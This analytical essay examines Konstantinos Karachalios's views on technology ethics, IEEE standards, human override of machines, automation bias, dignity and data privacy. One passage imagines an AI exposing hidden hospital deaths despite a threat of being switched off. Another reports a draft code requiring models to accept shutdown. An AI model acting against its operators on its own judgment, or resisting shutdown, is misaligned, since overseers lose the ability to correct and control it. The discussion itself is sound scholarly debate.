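# Konstantinos Karachalios on technology ethics, human agency and wellbeing over growth

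## Karachalios, IEEE and the claim that technology is not neutral

Konstantinos Karachalios is an engineer who became managing director of the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA) in 2012 and pushed it into work on the ethics of intelligent systems. IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is the world's largest technical professional organisation. Its standards arm, IEEE SA, publishes its technical standards, including the Wi-Fi family. In testimony, talks and essays, he has argued that technology is not neutral, that people must keep the power to overrule machines, that business models built on tracking people endanger democracy, and that growth is a poor measure of progress.

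He studied mechanical engineering at the University of Stuttgart and took a doctorate there in nuclear reactor safety. After working on French-German simulations of large nuclear accidents, he spent 25 years at the European Patent Office. He headed its academy, managed its technical cooperation with Africa and the Middle East, served as its envoy to several United Nations bodies, and co-edited a book of scenarios on the future of intellectual property. *People on the Move* (2012), a bulletin of the American standards institute ANSI, reported his move to IEEE SA that August. He had left the post by May 2024, when IEEE's *Live-stream Event on Sunday, 19 May 2024* (2024) listed him as former managing director. A speaker's biography from the same year, printed with Karachalios's *Leadership Strategies for Innovation and Technology*, describes him as strategic advisor to IEEE's executive director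 and chair of the Resilient Futures Consortium, an alliance of organisations and individuals.

A standard is an agreed technical document, and nobody has to follow one unless a law or a contract makes it binding. Karachalios told the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence that Wi-Fi is voluntary, "but everybody uses it because it is useful" (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2017). A laptop that does not follow the Wi-Fi specification cannot join other people's networks, so each new adopter gives other manufacturers more reason to follow it. An ethics standard does not create this incentive by itself, because a firm that never asks its users about privacy can still sell a product that works.

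### The argument before the Lords

On 17 October 2017, Baroness Grender asked Karachalios how developers could keep bias out of algorithms. He did not think they could. He suggested replacing the word "bias" with "human preferences", which he saw as part of being human: "You can never be neutral; it is us." People project their preferences into the systems they engineer, including the algorithms and the data. If the makers state a preference openly, others can dispute it and hold them to account. If the output is presented as fact, the preference still shapes it but is hidden, which he called dangerous. He therefore wanted preferences to be disclosed: "We cannot have bias-free anything, but at least it can be explicit."

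Suppose a bank scores loan applicants by computer and refuses everyone below 600. Whoever chose that cut-off decided how many reliable borrowers the bank would turn away to avoid one default, though rejected applicants see only a number.

Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics who gave evidence beside him, answered the same question differently. Winfield said a biased AI is a badly designed one, resulting from carelessness with data and from design teams that do not resemble the society they serve. The two men presented their answers as agreement, but they did not fully agree on whether good engineering can remove bias. Winfield thought it could, whereas Karachalios thought some bias always remains and the issue is who gets to see it. The loan example favours Karachalios, since every cut-off involves a judgement about whose loss matters more. Winfield's view fits plain defects better,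 such as a camera that cannot track dark-skinned faces.

Being explicit also requires more than publication. Karachalios pointed out that a system with open source code is fully transparent and yet "does not explain anything". An applicant who learns why they were refused still needs somebody with the power to overturn the decision, so the law also has a role.

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig had argued in the 1990s that "code is law", meaning that software permits and forbids conduct online much as a statute does. Karachalios told the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence that code now stood above law, and he urged its members to reclaim the territory they were losing. Taken literally, this claim is too strong, because the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR), which he praised in the same session for forcing decisions into the open, is a law that binds code. His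 later answers support a narrower complaint about enforcement. After the Las Vegas massacre earlier that month, he said, news feeds on Google and Facebook had carried terrible fake stories with no journalist to supervise them, and people let it pass because a computer was involved. On this account, lawmakers and the public are at fault for excusing conduct by software that they would punish in an editor.

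Karachalios was harshest about his own profession. He said that software architects and engineers were not taking ethical considerations into account, and that an engineer who does not reflect on the work is a danger to everybody else, "just a war machine". The engineering community, he said, had to stop being a war machine against society. He takes the phrase from the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze and explains it in *The Five Singularities We Have Created*, an essay for the children's rights charity 5Rights Foundation. He means a system that recognises no constraint except its own temporary limits, and so imposes itself on everyone else as a "fact", whether or not it involves weapons or malice. This applies his argument about hidden preferences to a whole profession. But he adds in the essay that science and technology serve a second war machine, "turbo-capitalism", whose only purpose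 is exponential growth. If so, self-reflection will have limited effect, because engineers still work for employers who pursue that growth.

He also wanted software engineers to work as civil engineers do. People who build a bridge are sure, or almost sure, that it will stand, whereas software firms release beta versions and let others deal with the consequences. This is a good argument for testing before release, but it gives less support to the claim that technology carries values, since the bridges that are the best-known example in the debate over neutrality were structurally sound.

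### Can an artifact hold a value?

Value neutrality is the view that a technology carries no values of its own and that only its use is good or bad. For example, the same knife can peel an orange or kill a man. Most philosophers of technology reject the view, but many engineers hold it, and in 2014 the philosopher Joseph Pitt gave it a full defence.

Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reconstructs Pitt's reasoning. If artifacts contained values in any interesting sense, an observer should be able to find them there, but observers cannot. So artifacts either contain no values or contain them only in a trivial sense. The argument relies on Pitt's definition of a value as someone's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, one that motivates action, which a material like concrete cannot give. If shown the blueprint of a road bridge, Pitt would ask where the value is, since the clearance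 is a number, like the depth of the roadbed. He grants that engineers weigh risks and costs and that their choices reflect this, but he thinks the same is true of every human decision and so is not special to technology. He also suspects that people talk about values in machines in order to blame the machines for what they did themselves.

The bridge example comes from Langdon Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), which describes some two hundred low overpasses on Long Island's parkways, many with as little as nine feet of clearance. According to Winner, the New York planner Robert Moses had them built low to keep out twelve-foot buses, and so to keep poor and black passengers from reaching the public park at Jones Beach. Historians have since disputed the story, but it still works as an illustration. It also shows the limit of Karachalios's comparison, because an inspector who checked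 only whether the bridges would bear their load would have passed all of them.

Winner's other main example suits Karachalios better, because nobody in it meant any harm. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that cut costs by five to seven dollars a ton. Each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it. The number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and about 32,000 jobs had gone by the end of the 1970s. Winner attributes this to decades of agricultural research that tended to favour big producers, rather than to a plot. The machine's price and scale settled who could adopt it before any farmer made a choice. This weakens the defence that technology is neutral and that the losses came only from adopting the machine in a particular economy, not from a value inside it.

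Miller answers Pitt's demand for evidence with a test. An artifact embodies a value if its function is value-laden, the function needs certain physical features, and nothing else reasonably justifies those features. One of Miller's cases is city benches with high bars between the seats, which stop homeless people from lying down. Applying the test takes judgment, since a council could say that the bars help old people to stand up, and someone would then have to decide whether that justification is reasonable. Miller has a stronger answer to the charge of triviality, which is that values built into hardware last. A city can repeal a discriminatory rule quickly, but to make the New York subway accessible to disabled people it would have to dig much of it up again.

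Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, also rejects neutrality but thinks Miller has not refuted Pitt. Pitt can agree that a danger sign needs a certain shape and reflective surface, and still insist that the metal itself is neutral with respect to safety. Heyndels thinks Pitt goes wrong earlier, by treating an artifact as a mere physical object. Unlike a lump of iron, a hammer can malfunction, so a description of the hammer that leaves out its function is incomplete. People can establish functions by investigation, as biologists do with the heart, and can find harmful functions that no designer intended. Once we know that a sea dike exists to keep people from drowning, we can easily identify the value it embodies.

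A modest form of Karachalios's claim survives Pitt's objections. It requires only that designers settle contested matters in advance, in ways that the people affected cannot see, not that the materials themselves contain values. Pitt concedes that designers settle such matters in advance. His challenge is easier to meet for software than for concrete, because a program's goal and thresholds are written in its code, though a reader must know what the program is for to recognise them as choices about people. Pitt's worry about blame does not apply to Karachalios, who uses the argument to put more responsibility on engineers.

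In the 5Rights essay, Karachalios proposes that technologists offer "our neutral and well-informed technical expertise" to the people who draft regulations, which conflicts with his view that technologists are never neutral. The charitable reading is that he means disinterested. He had told the Lords that the hundreds of people working on IEEE's data projects had no agenda and took no multinational's money, and a referee can be impartial between two teams while enforcing rules that somebody chose. But he argued in 2017 that preferences do most harm when people present them as fact, and an adviser who claims neutrality does just that. Offering disinterested expertise while declaring one's preferences would fit what he says elsewhere, and the essay does declare some, for children's rights and a habitable planet. "Neutral" is probably a slip, but it matters coming from the head of a standards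 body, whose influence over regulators depends partly on looking neutral.

### What IEEE built

IEEE SA started its Global Initiative on the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems in April 2016. Karachalios told the Lords, "I launched the initiative on ethical aspects". In *Ethical Standards for AI/AS Development*, an article for the association's teaching site, IEEE Standards University, he credits IEEE SA as a body. Both accounts can be true, since he was its managing director. *Konstantinos Karachalios*, a biography published by ITU, the UN telecommunications agency, adds that he championed social and ethical questions on IEEE's Management Council.

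John C. Havens, a writer on technology and wellbeing, ran the initiative as executive director, and volunteer committees wrote its texts. Winfield, for instance, co-chaired the committee on general principles and led the working group on transparency. So the words of *Ethically Aligned Design*, the initiative's main publication, are not Karachalios's own, even where he agrees with them.

More than a hundred contributors produced the first version of that volume in 2016. It listed over eighty issues, with candidate recommendations for technologists, and IEEE SA published it to invite criticism. A second version followed in December 2017 and a finished edition in 2019. The finished edition opens with eight general principles: human rights, wellbeing, data agency (a person's control over their own data), effectiveness, transparency, accountability, awareness of misuse, and competence. Most of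 the book covers particular fields, such as law, policy and affective computing. Members of the initiative were also tasked with proposing standards, and their proposals led to the IEEE 7000 series. Later standards in and alongside the series cover wellbeing and children's data.

IEEE also revised its Code of Ethics, which binds its members. The first clause commits them to the safety, health and welfare of the public, and now also "to strive to comply with ethical design and sustainable development practices". In *The Four Words Defining our Future*, a lecture to IEEE members in Britain and Ireland, Karachalios (2020) showed the clause on a slide and explained "ethics" as "responsible design". IEEE's board of directors is responsible for the code, and his part in the new wording is unclear.

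IEEE 7000, published in 2021, comes closest to turning his argument into a procedure. A design team first describes the planned system and lists everyone it will affect, including people who will never use it. The team asks these people what good and harm they expect, then examines the answers through several ethical traditions, considering the system's consequences, the duties at stake and the effect on people's character. It sorts the results into core values and notes what each one means in this setting, and managers rank the values. The team writes a requirement for each value, and engineers translate the requirement into features that a tester can check.

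For example, a team might be designing a robot to look after an old woman at home. Her daughter wants to know at once if she falls, but the woman does not want a camera on her while she dresses. The team records safety and privacy as core values, notes that privacy here means not being watched undressed, and writes a requirement that the woman decides when the robot may film. The engineers then fit a shutter over the lens and add a floor sensor that detects a fall when the shutter is closed.

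Throughout, the team keeps a register that links each feature to the value behind it. This makes the team's preferences explicit in Karachalios's sense, because the daughter or a regulator can see which trade-offs the team made and object to them. The weakness is that the company selects the people to consult and ranks the values. Conforming to IEEE 7000 shows that the company followed the steps, not that it built a decent robot.

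The bias standard, IEEE 7003, is similar. Karachalios told the Lords that the project aimed to define unacceptable bias precisely. The finished standard, which IEEE published in early 2025, centres on a "bias profile", a running record of the decisions about bias that developers make over a system's life. The profile makes those decisions explicit, as he wanted, but does less to provide the precise definition he hoped for.

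### Do codes and voluntary standards change conduct?

The most direct experiment concerns a different professional body, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which updated its code of ethics in 2018. For *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. The participants read eleven short scenarios and said what they would do about the ethical decision in each. The researchers told some of them, but not others, to consider the ACM code. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly. In NC State's announcement (2018), Emerson Murphy-Hill says an up-to-date code is still worth having but asks what else the profession could do to promote ethical behaviour.

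A sample of 168 can miss a small effect, and people's answers about imaginary cases are an imperfect guide to what they do at work. The researchers also tested the effect of reading a code once, not of years of membership in a profession that enforces one. Even so, the result gives little reason to expect much from a new clause in the IEEE code. News stories about misconduct might work better. According to the research digest It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), participants in the same study who knew a news story about a particular kind of misconduct were less likely to say they would commit it. The sample for that comparison was very small, and people who follow such stories may care more to begin with.

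Brent Mittelstadt, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in 2019 that principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI. Medicine also relies on principles, he wrote, but doctors have four things that AI developers lack: a shared aim of serving the patient's interest, a long professional history, tested methods for turning principles into practice, and courts and licensing boards that can end a career. IEEE 7000 is a serious attempt to provide such methods, but because it is voluntary, it cannot provide enforcement by courts or licensing boards.

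Karachalios would probably accept this, because he never offered standards as a replacement for law. When Lord St John of Bletso contrasted the "hard" approach of the GDPR with a "soft" one, he answered: "We are making the soft approach before the hard approach comes." He told the same House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence to mandate human oversight of critical systems and to stop accepting unfinished work from engineers. He favours starting with the soft approach because engineers, unlike legislators, are present when a system takes shape. He also thought good regulation would speed technology up, since people will not adopt what they have reason to distrust. When Viscount Ridley objected that bad regulation can stifle good things, Karachalios agreed.

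The order he proposes carries a risk he did not discuss, which is that companies can cite a voluntary standard as a reason why no law is needed. Winfield described a better outcome, in which ethical principles shape standards and legislators then make some of those standards compulsory, especially where safety is at stake. Which outcome happens depends on whether anybody uses the standards enough to show that they work.

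Recent evidence on that is limited and comes from IEEE. IEEE Europe (2026) describes a discussion held in Vienna on 12 May 2026, which presented datahub.tirol, a regional data infrastructure in Austria, as an example of engineering with IEEE 7000. An IEEE SA director moderated, and one of the two speakers had contributed to the project. IEEE Europe reports a full room and strong interest from industry, but doesn't identify any feature of the data hub that anyone changed or abandoned because of the procedure.

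## Human agency, dignity and the limits of machine intelligence

When Karachalios asked Parliament to mandate human oversight, he had in mind Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer. Petrov was on duty in a bunker on the night of 25 to 26 September 1983 when the computers of the Soviet early-warning system reported an American attack. He correctly decided that the computers were wrong. Karachalios summarised Petrov's answer to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence as "We know better. We made you". His "Stanislav Petrov theorem" is the rule that people must always be able to tell a machine that it is wrong and act on their own judgement instead. This is part of human agency, the power of people to decide and act for themselves, and without it he sees "not much future for us".

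The story supports the rule, but for a different reason than the two sentences give. In interviews years later, Petrov said that the system had shown only five missiles, and that nobody starts a war with five. So he had a reason for doubt that did not depend on who had made the machine. In this case the makers did not know better, because they had not foreseen that sunlight reflecting off high clouds could look like a missile launch.

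The power to overrule a machine protects people only if those who hold it can judge when to use it. People remember Petrov partly because the machine was wrong. In 2002, two aircraft were on a collision course over Überlingen in southern Germany. One crew received an automatic instruction to climb and an order from the air traffic controller to descend. They obeyed the controller, and the aircraft collided, killing 71 people.

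In an interview with Byron Reese for the podcast Voices in AI, Karachalios distinguishes automated systems, which repeat the same work and can be very dumb, from intelligent ones. An intelligent system that helps run a power grid, a city's safety or military surveillance could cause havoc if it went wrong, so he wants teams working alongside it who understand how it works and when it fails. Although he admires Petrov, he says these people must not be isolated, each waiting alone in a bunker to avert a nuclear war.

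He wanted the law to require human oversight of both critical systems and systems that influence public opinion, such as news feeds. The second demand is much harder to meet because, while a team can watch a power grid, nobody can approve every item in millions of personal feeds. Overseers would have to set rules, check samples and step in when something looked wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that overseers supervising from that distance see harm to individuals late. Karachalios asked the Lords for more, namely human supervision of the final outcome wherever it is critically important to other people.

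### Do people overrule wrong advice?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and to discount information that contradicts them. If this bias is strong, people will seldom use a legal right to overrule a machine, so the right will do little good.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested this in three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people. The participants solved puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is usually wrong. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people want to say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult a chatbot, and the researchers used hidden prompts to randomly make it right on some trials and wrong on others.

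Futurism's *Just Giving Up* describes an experiment with 359 participants in which people who consulted a chatbot followed its advice 92.7 per cent of the time when it was right and 79.8 per cent when it was wrong. The 13-point difference shows that they could tell good advice from bad, but only to some extent. Using the chatbot was optional, so these rates may overstate how readily everyone would follow it. Shaw and Nave call the behaviour "cognitive surrender", which Wharton Executive Education (2026) explains as uncritically accepting an AI's answers in place of one's own reasoning.

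Another of the experiments is somewhat encouraging for Karachalios. Half of its 450 participants received a 20-cent bonus and were told at once whether each answer was right. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, this raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20 to 42 per cent. Participants received the money and the feedback together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. If it was mainly the feedback that helped, the result applies poorly to a missile bunker, where real attacks are too rare for anybody to learn from them.

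These were members of the public doing short puzzles, whereas Karachalios wants trained teams. But training alone may not be enough. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 finding that dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, and an employer can change at least the last two.

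The information overseers see seems to matter a good deal. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 items on which an AI model had low confidence. The model got 76 of them wrong. One form of assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, but did not raise it significantly where the model was wrong. People who saw the model's outputs adopted its wrong answers more often than not. In a fact-checking study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), some kinds of help did the most good when the AI was right and the most harm when it was wrong, so overall accuracy did not rise. Another kind did no measurable harm when the AI was wrong, and the paper suggests that search results and lists of evidence may stay useful even when the AI's verdict is mistaken. A team overseeing a power grid should therefore see the readings, and preferably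 form a view, before it sees the machine's conclusion, much as Petrov could count the missiles for himself.

### Oversight in current rules

The European Union has written much of what Karachalios asked for into law. Article 14 of its AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which is close to his proposal for trained teams. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers systems intended to influence how people vote, but not ordinary news feeds, so it meets only part of his demand about public opinion.

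The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, set its rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products to apply a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Even the original 2026 date was almost nine years after Karachalios gave evidence to the Lords.

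Whether a legal duty of oversight works still depends on how employers organise the job. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* asks that overseers know they may override the system, that their training include cases where it is known to be wrong, and that overriding it not harm their careers. An employer can easily break the last condition without meaning to. If a bank judges its loan officers by how many files they close in a day, an officer who stops to question the computer's score will look slow.

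*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reports on a draft code for the company's own models that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. Such a code would make a refusal like Petrov's effective, since nobody can overrule a machine that resists shutdown, but somebody would still have to notice that the machine is wrong.

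### Dilemmas and strong emergence

Karachalios's belief that people know better than their machines is tied to an unusual view of intelligence. He told the Lords that human intelligence is the capacity to pose a dilemma that other people do not want to see. Choosing between given options does not count, because a chicken does that when it picks up one seed rather than another. In Voices in AI he defines a dilemma as a problem with only bad outcomes for the person who poses it. For example, someone sees an injustice that everyone around her tolerates, and speaks out although she may be killed or her family persecuted. The community gains even though she loses. He said that no computer can pose such a dilemma.

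Reese offered as a counterexample an experiment he had read about, in which rats could attempt a puzzle for a big reward or decline it for a small one. Karachalios replied that this was only a problem, since the rat did not endanger itself by trying. But when Reese asked whether some animals act altruistically for their group, Karachalios agreed that they do. He then turned to politics, by which he means a space where people can challenge authority and survive. The concession weakens his account, because if animals also make sacrifices for others, sacrifice alone does not set humans apart, though open dissent might.

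He calls this human capacity strongly emergent. A property is emergent if a whole system has it and none of its parts does. A person can have a sense of humour, though no single cell has one. The emergence is weak if we could explain the property by knowing enough about the parts, as we can explain water by the bonds between hydrogen and oxygen. It is strong if no amount of study of the parts could explain the property. Reese called strong emergence highly controversial and asked whether a sufficiently complicated machine could show it. Karachalios answered, "No, never". He argued that anything we can explain by its conditions was already present in them, whereas a decision to sacrifice oneself comes from a source we do not know.

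This argument has two gaps. The first is that something nobody has explained may still be explainable. Biologists can account for some sacrifices, such as that of a honeybee that dies after stinging an intruder and so protects a hive of relatives who share its genes. This does not explain why a dissident would die for strangers, but it gives some reason to expect that more kinds of sacrifice can be explained.

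The second gap is more serious, because it remains even if he is right about strong emergence. If we could not have learned from studying neurons that people would pose dilemmas, we cannot learn from studying chips that machines will not. To rule machines out, he needs the further premise that the capacity to pose dilemmas comes from something machines cannot have. He had mentioned the soul or the spirit to the Lords, but said only that "We must leave it open", which is far more cautious than "never". In the interview he also declined to say whether the Earth as a whole might be strongly emergent, and it is hard to see why he should then be certain about machines.

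Much of his argument also depends on how he defines a dilemma. An AI reviewing a hospital's records might report that managers are hiding deaths, even though it has been told that they will switch it off if it does. If Karachalios answers that the machine has lost nothing, because being switched off does not matter to it, then his test is about having something to lose. That may be an important difference between people and today's machines, but it is not a difference in intelligence. He is describing something closer to moral courage, since by his test a physicist who makes a great discovery in a safe and well-paid job has not shown human intelligence.

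Karachalios objects to reductionism, by which he means the belief that a human being is no more than a data-processing machine. The opposing view deserves a better hearing than he gives it. Philosophers who hold a computational theory of mind make a more careful claim, that thinking depends on how a system processes information and not on what it is made of. Reese put it to him that enough connected artificial neurons, each doing what a real one does, should function like a brain. The argument is stronger if we imagine surgeons replacing a woman's neurons with artificial ones, one at a time. She talks and behaves as before at every stage, so anyone who thinks her mind has gone must explain when and why.

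Karachalios replied that Reese's example assumes the brain is a very good computer and ignores the other sources of our intelligence. He is right that the example is inconclusive, since the artificial neurons might copy the signals and still leave out something important. But he also called reductionism a religion, which is unfair because scientists can test computational explanations of sight or memory against what people see and remember, and discard those that fail. He conceded that his own position was "not a scientific argument", and he proposed no test of it.

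The sociologist Lord Giddens had offered a more promising objection at the Lords session. He drew on the philosopher John Searle, who argued that a computer could follow rules for producing Chinese sentences without knowing what the words mean. Giddens added that knowing what words mean requires acting in the world and belonging to a society. His objection is better than an appeal to mystery because he specified what machines lack. That also makes it less final, since engineers can build machines that act in the world.

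AI has since solved major open problems in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2026, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. Karachalios had told Reese that tools "can never be intelligent themselves" and only make people faster and more accurate. The first claim is now false in the ordinary sense of "intelligent", and the second badly understates what the machines do. The results don't affect his claim about dilemmas, because a machine has nothing at stake in a proof and he had never treated problem-solving as distinctively human. But this also means that no achievement in mathematics or science could ever count against that claim.

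The results also weaken half of the Petrov theorem. "We made you" is still true, but "We know better" is now false in some fields and may become false in others. The rule needs a different justification, and Winfield gave one at the same session when he said that humans must be responsible because an AI never can be. Someone who must answer for a decision needs the power to reject it, even if the machine's decisions are usually better.

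### From mystery to dignity

Karachalios cares about the theory because of what he thinks it does to people. He told Reese that there will be political and social consequences if we keep using a language that reduces humanity. For this reason he prefers "intelligent systems" to "artificial intelligence", a term that in his view hides more than it reveals and draws attention away from human agency. He also recalled a United Nations conference that celebrated a humanoid robot. When somebody asked its inventor what it was for, he talked for five minutes and then said that others would build one if he did not. Karachalios found this cynical and nihilistic, and warned that if we make machines citizens, we will end up treating citizens like machines.

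This is a prediction about behaviour, and he gives little evidence for it. Cardiologists describe the heart as a pump without losing respect for their patients, and many slave owners believed that the people they owned had immortal souls. A warehouse that rates its staff only by parcels per hour does treat them like machines, but its managers don't need a theory of mind to do that. Karachalios's objection to machines that pretend to be people is stronger, because it holds whichever theory of mind is true. Reese mentioned ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot whose users confided in it although they knew it was a program, and said that its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, thought a machine that says "I understand" is telling a lie. "It is a manipulation", Karachalios agreed.

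It is also dangerous to base dignity on a special capacity. Karachalios said that many humans can pose dilemmas, but not all, and a newborn baby plainly cannot. If dignity came from this capacity, some people would have none. He avoids this conclusion by saying that human beings are a mystery to themselves and should respect one another in that mystery. That covers everyone, but it makes the argument about dilemmas and machines unnecessary. A person can matter because she can suffer and has her own life to lead, whether or not a computer could one day do everything she does.

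### The Council on Extended Intelligence

In 2018 Karachalios helped turn these ideas into an organisation, the Council on Extended Intelligence (CXI). Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, had met Havens, who ran IEEE's Global Initiative, at a round table on AI. Ito writes in *Embracing a Future with Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2018) that the two soon drafted the beginnings of the council. A founding meeting followed on 20 December 2017. IEEE SA and the Media Lab launched CXI on 22 June 2018 with about 50 members, who came to include Giddens and Lessig.

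The Council on Extended Intelligence (CXI) set out to develop a new account of intelligent machines, give people control over their digital identities, and find better measures of progress than growth. According to a footnote on its website, all three tasks come from a paper that Karachalios submitted to an OECD conference in Paris in October 2017, nine days after he spoke to the Lords. This is the clearest evidence of his personal influence on the council. He also sat on its leadership team with Ito, Andre Uhl, Katryna Dow, Tenzin Priyadarshi and Havens, the executive director.

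*The Case for Extended Intelligence*, published by the Council on Extended Intelligence in February 2019, defines extended intelligence as the "awareness resulting from values-driven participant design" among individuals, institutions and technology, with priority given to the flourishing of people and the environment. Havens, Uhl and Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, wrote the chapter that contains the definition. Participant design means that the people who will live with a system help to shape it. For example, a town that wanted driverless buses would ask its residents what the buses were for before asking engineers to specify them.

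This is hard to use as a definition. It describes a good way of designing things and calls the result intelligence, so it can't be used to judge how intelligent any person, machine or town is. The chapter is clearer about vocabulary. It uses "autonomous and intelligent systems" instead of "artificial intelligence" and refers to machines' capabilities, so that readers do not mistake machines for people.

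The council's outlook did not always match Karachalios's own. Uhl told InformationWeek's *MIT and IEEE partner to advance extended intelligence* that CXI would ask how people and machines can cooperate, not who is controlling whom. The Petrov theorem is about who controls whom, and that question remains even when people and machines cooperate, because partners sometimes disagree. Karachalios was also not always so sure that machines cannot be intelligent. *The Case for Extended Intelligence* quotes an essay he wrote with Ito, in which they imagine an "ambient intelligence" that includes the natural environment. They leave open whether intelligent machines are sophisticated enough to join it.

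CXI promised a follow-up report by the end of 2019, with the results of three practical programmes and readers' responses to the first report. It probably never appeared. The council's website lists only the February 2019 report, though a later one could have been published elsewhere. CXI lost one of its leading figures at MIT in September 2019, when Ito resigned from the Media Lab after The New Yorker published allegations about the lab's dealings with Jeffrey Epstein (Reif, 2019, *Fact-finding and action on the Media Lab*). His resignation may explain the missing report, but no public statement links the two. The council continued after he left. IEEE SA's *Introducing the Measurementality Series on Artificial Intelligence Systems*, which announced podcasts due to start in January 2021, still called it a joint programme with MIT.

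## Personal data, surveillance business models and children

Karachalios's argument about personal data concerns data agency, a person's control over who learns what about them and for what purpose. He told the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence that people no longer had this control, and that the issue was "not about money; it is very political".

Karachalios argues that people need to choose what they reveal and to whom, and that companies take that choice away by tracking them continuously. He reasons that this weakens democracy, because people without a private life cannot safely dissent.

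The first link is easy to accept. A teacher may be looking for another job, having fertility treatment and going to opposition meetings, and her headmaster has no right to know any of it. Karachalios told Reese that human beings are "intransparent", because nobody can read another person's thoughts on their forehead.

Karachalios describes in his 5Rights essay how power has changed. Schools, barracks, factories and prisons used to control people with walls, but now people carry devices that give them access to what they need and record what they do. He calls the result "homo transparensis", a new human species that is transparent to watchers who stay hidden.

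Consent is supposed to prevent this. Lord Levene told the Lords committee that a website usually shows an eight-page document, almost nobody reads it, and everybody clicks "yes". Karachalios calls this "broken consent". Shorter documents would not fully fix it, because users must usually accept all the terms or go without the service, and they cannot foresee what a company will infer by combining their data with other records.

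The third link matters most politically. Karachalios compares tracking to the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard in a central tower can see into every cell. The prisoners cannot tell when he is looking, so they behave as if he always is. The philosopher Michel Foucault used the design as a model of modern power. In Karachalios's version, the guard also sees the past through stored records and the future through predictions.

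The comparison is only partly right. Bentham's prisoners behave because they know about the tower, whereas Karachalios told Reese that people today do not feel the manipulation. People who do not feel watched have no reason to censor themselves. There is evidence that known surveillance makes people cautious. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in June 2013. But that was state surveillance that had just been front-page news.

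Hidden tracking also threatens dissent by exposing people's private lives. Karachalios's example is David Petraeus, who resigned as director of the CIA in 2012 after the FBI discovered an affair through emails. Karachalios argues that if the head of the surveillance machine could not protect his private life, nobody can. The example is awkward because federal agents, not advertisers, found the emails, and Petraeus later pleaded guilty to mishandling classified information. In a more fitting case from 2021, a Catholic newsletter used commercially available location data from a gay dating app to expose a senior official of the US bishops' conference, who resigned. A party or an employer could do the same to a troublesome opponent.

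Karachalios is also inconsistent about who is in control. He told Reese that nobody controls the machine, but in the essay he asks who "the true emperors of our era" are and writes of "masters of the cloud". The second account is more useful to legislators, who need an identifiable company to regulate.

### Buying a pair of shoes

Karachalios gives the example of a man who wants to buy shoes. A shop needs to know his size and that he can pay. If he orders online, it also needs a delivery address. It doesn't need his birth date, his wife's name or a record of what he read last week.

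An online shopper who is being tracked can give away much of this before he has chosen a pair. His internet address shows roughly where he is. A cookie, or the combination of settings on his device, lets advertising companies recognise him from one site to the next. If he has been reading about divorce lawyers and debt, they can guess at the state of his marriage and finances. Companies whose code runs on the shop's pages can make these guesses, though the shop may never see them.

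Karachalios told Voices in AI that he would like people to have a personal software agent that accompanies them online and shares only the information a transaction requires. If a shop's system requested a size, a payment, an address and a birth date, the agent would give the shop the size and payment, send the address only to the courier, and withhold the birth date. "This is possible, it's not difficult", he said of using AI to regain some agency. He also wanted new internet protocols that do not make people transparent in the first place.

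The hard part is deciding who runs the agent, because it needs access to nearly all of its user's personal data in order to withhold most of it from others. If an advertising company supplies the agent, that company could still get the man's data. Alex Pentland, an MIT computer scientist and a member of the Council on Extended Intelligence, wanted such agents to be legal fiduciaries, bound like lawyers to act in the user's interest. He acknowledged in 2019 that their legal standing was unclear.

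A cryptographic method called selective disclosure lets a customer prove one fact to a shop while keeping others hidden. A public authority takes each fact about a person, such as her name, her birth date and the statement "over 18", adds a random number to it and scrambles the pair into a code. It then signs the list of codes. To buy wine, she gives the shop the signed list but reveals only "over 18" and its random number. The shop scrambles these again and checks that the result is on the list. It learns nothing from the other codes. However, two shops that receive the same list can tell that they have the same customer. The authority can prevent this by giving her many lists and letting her use each one once.

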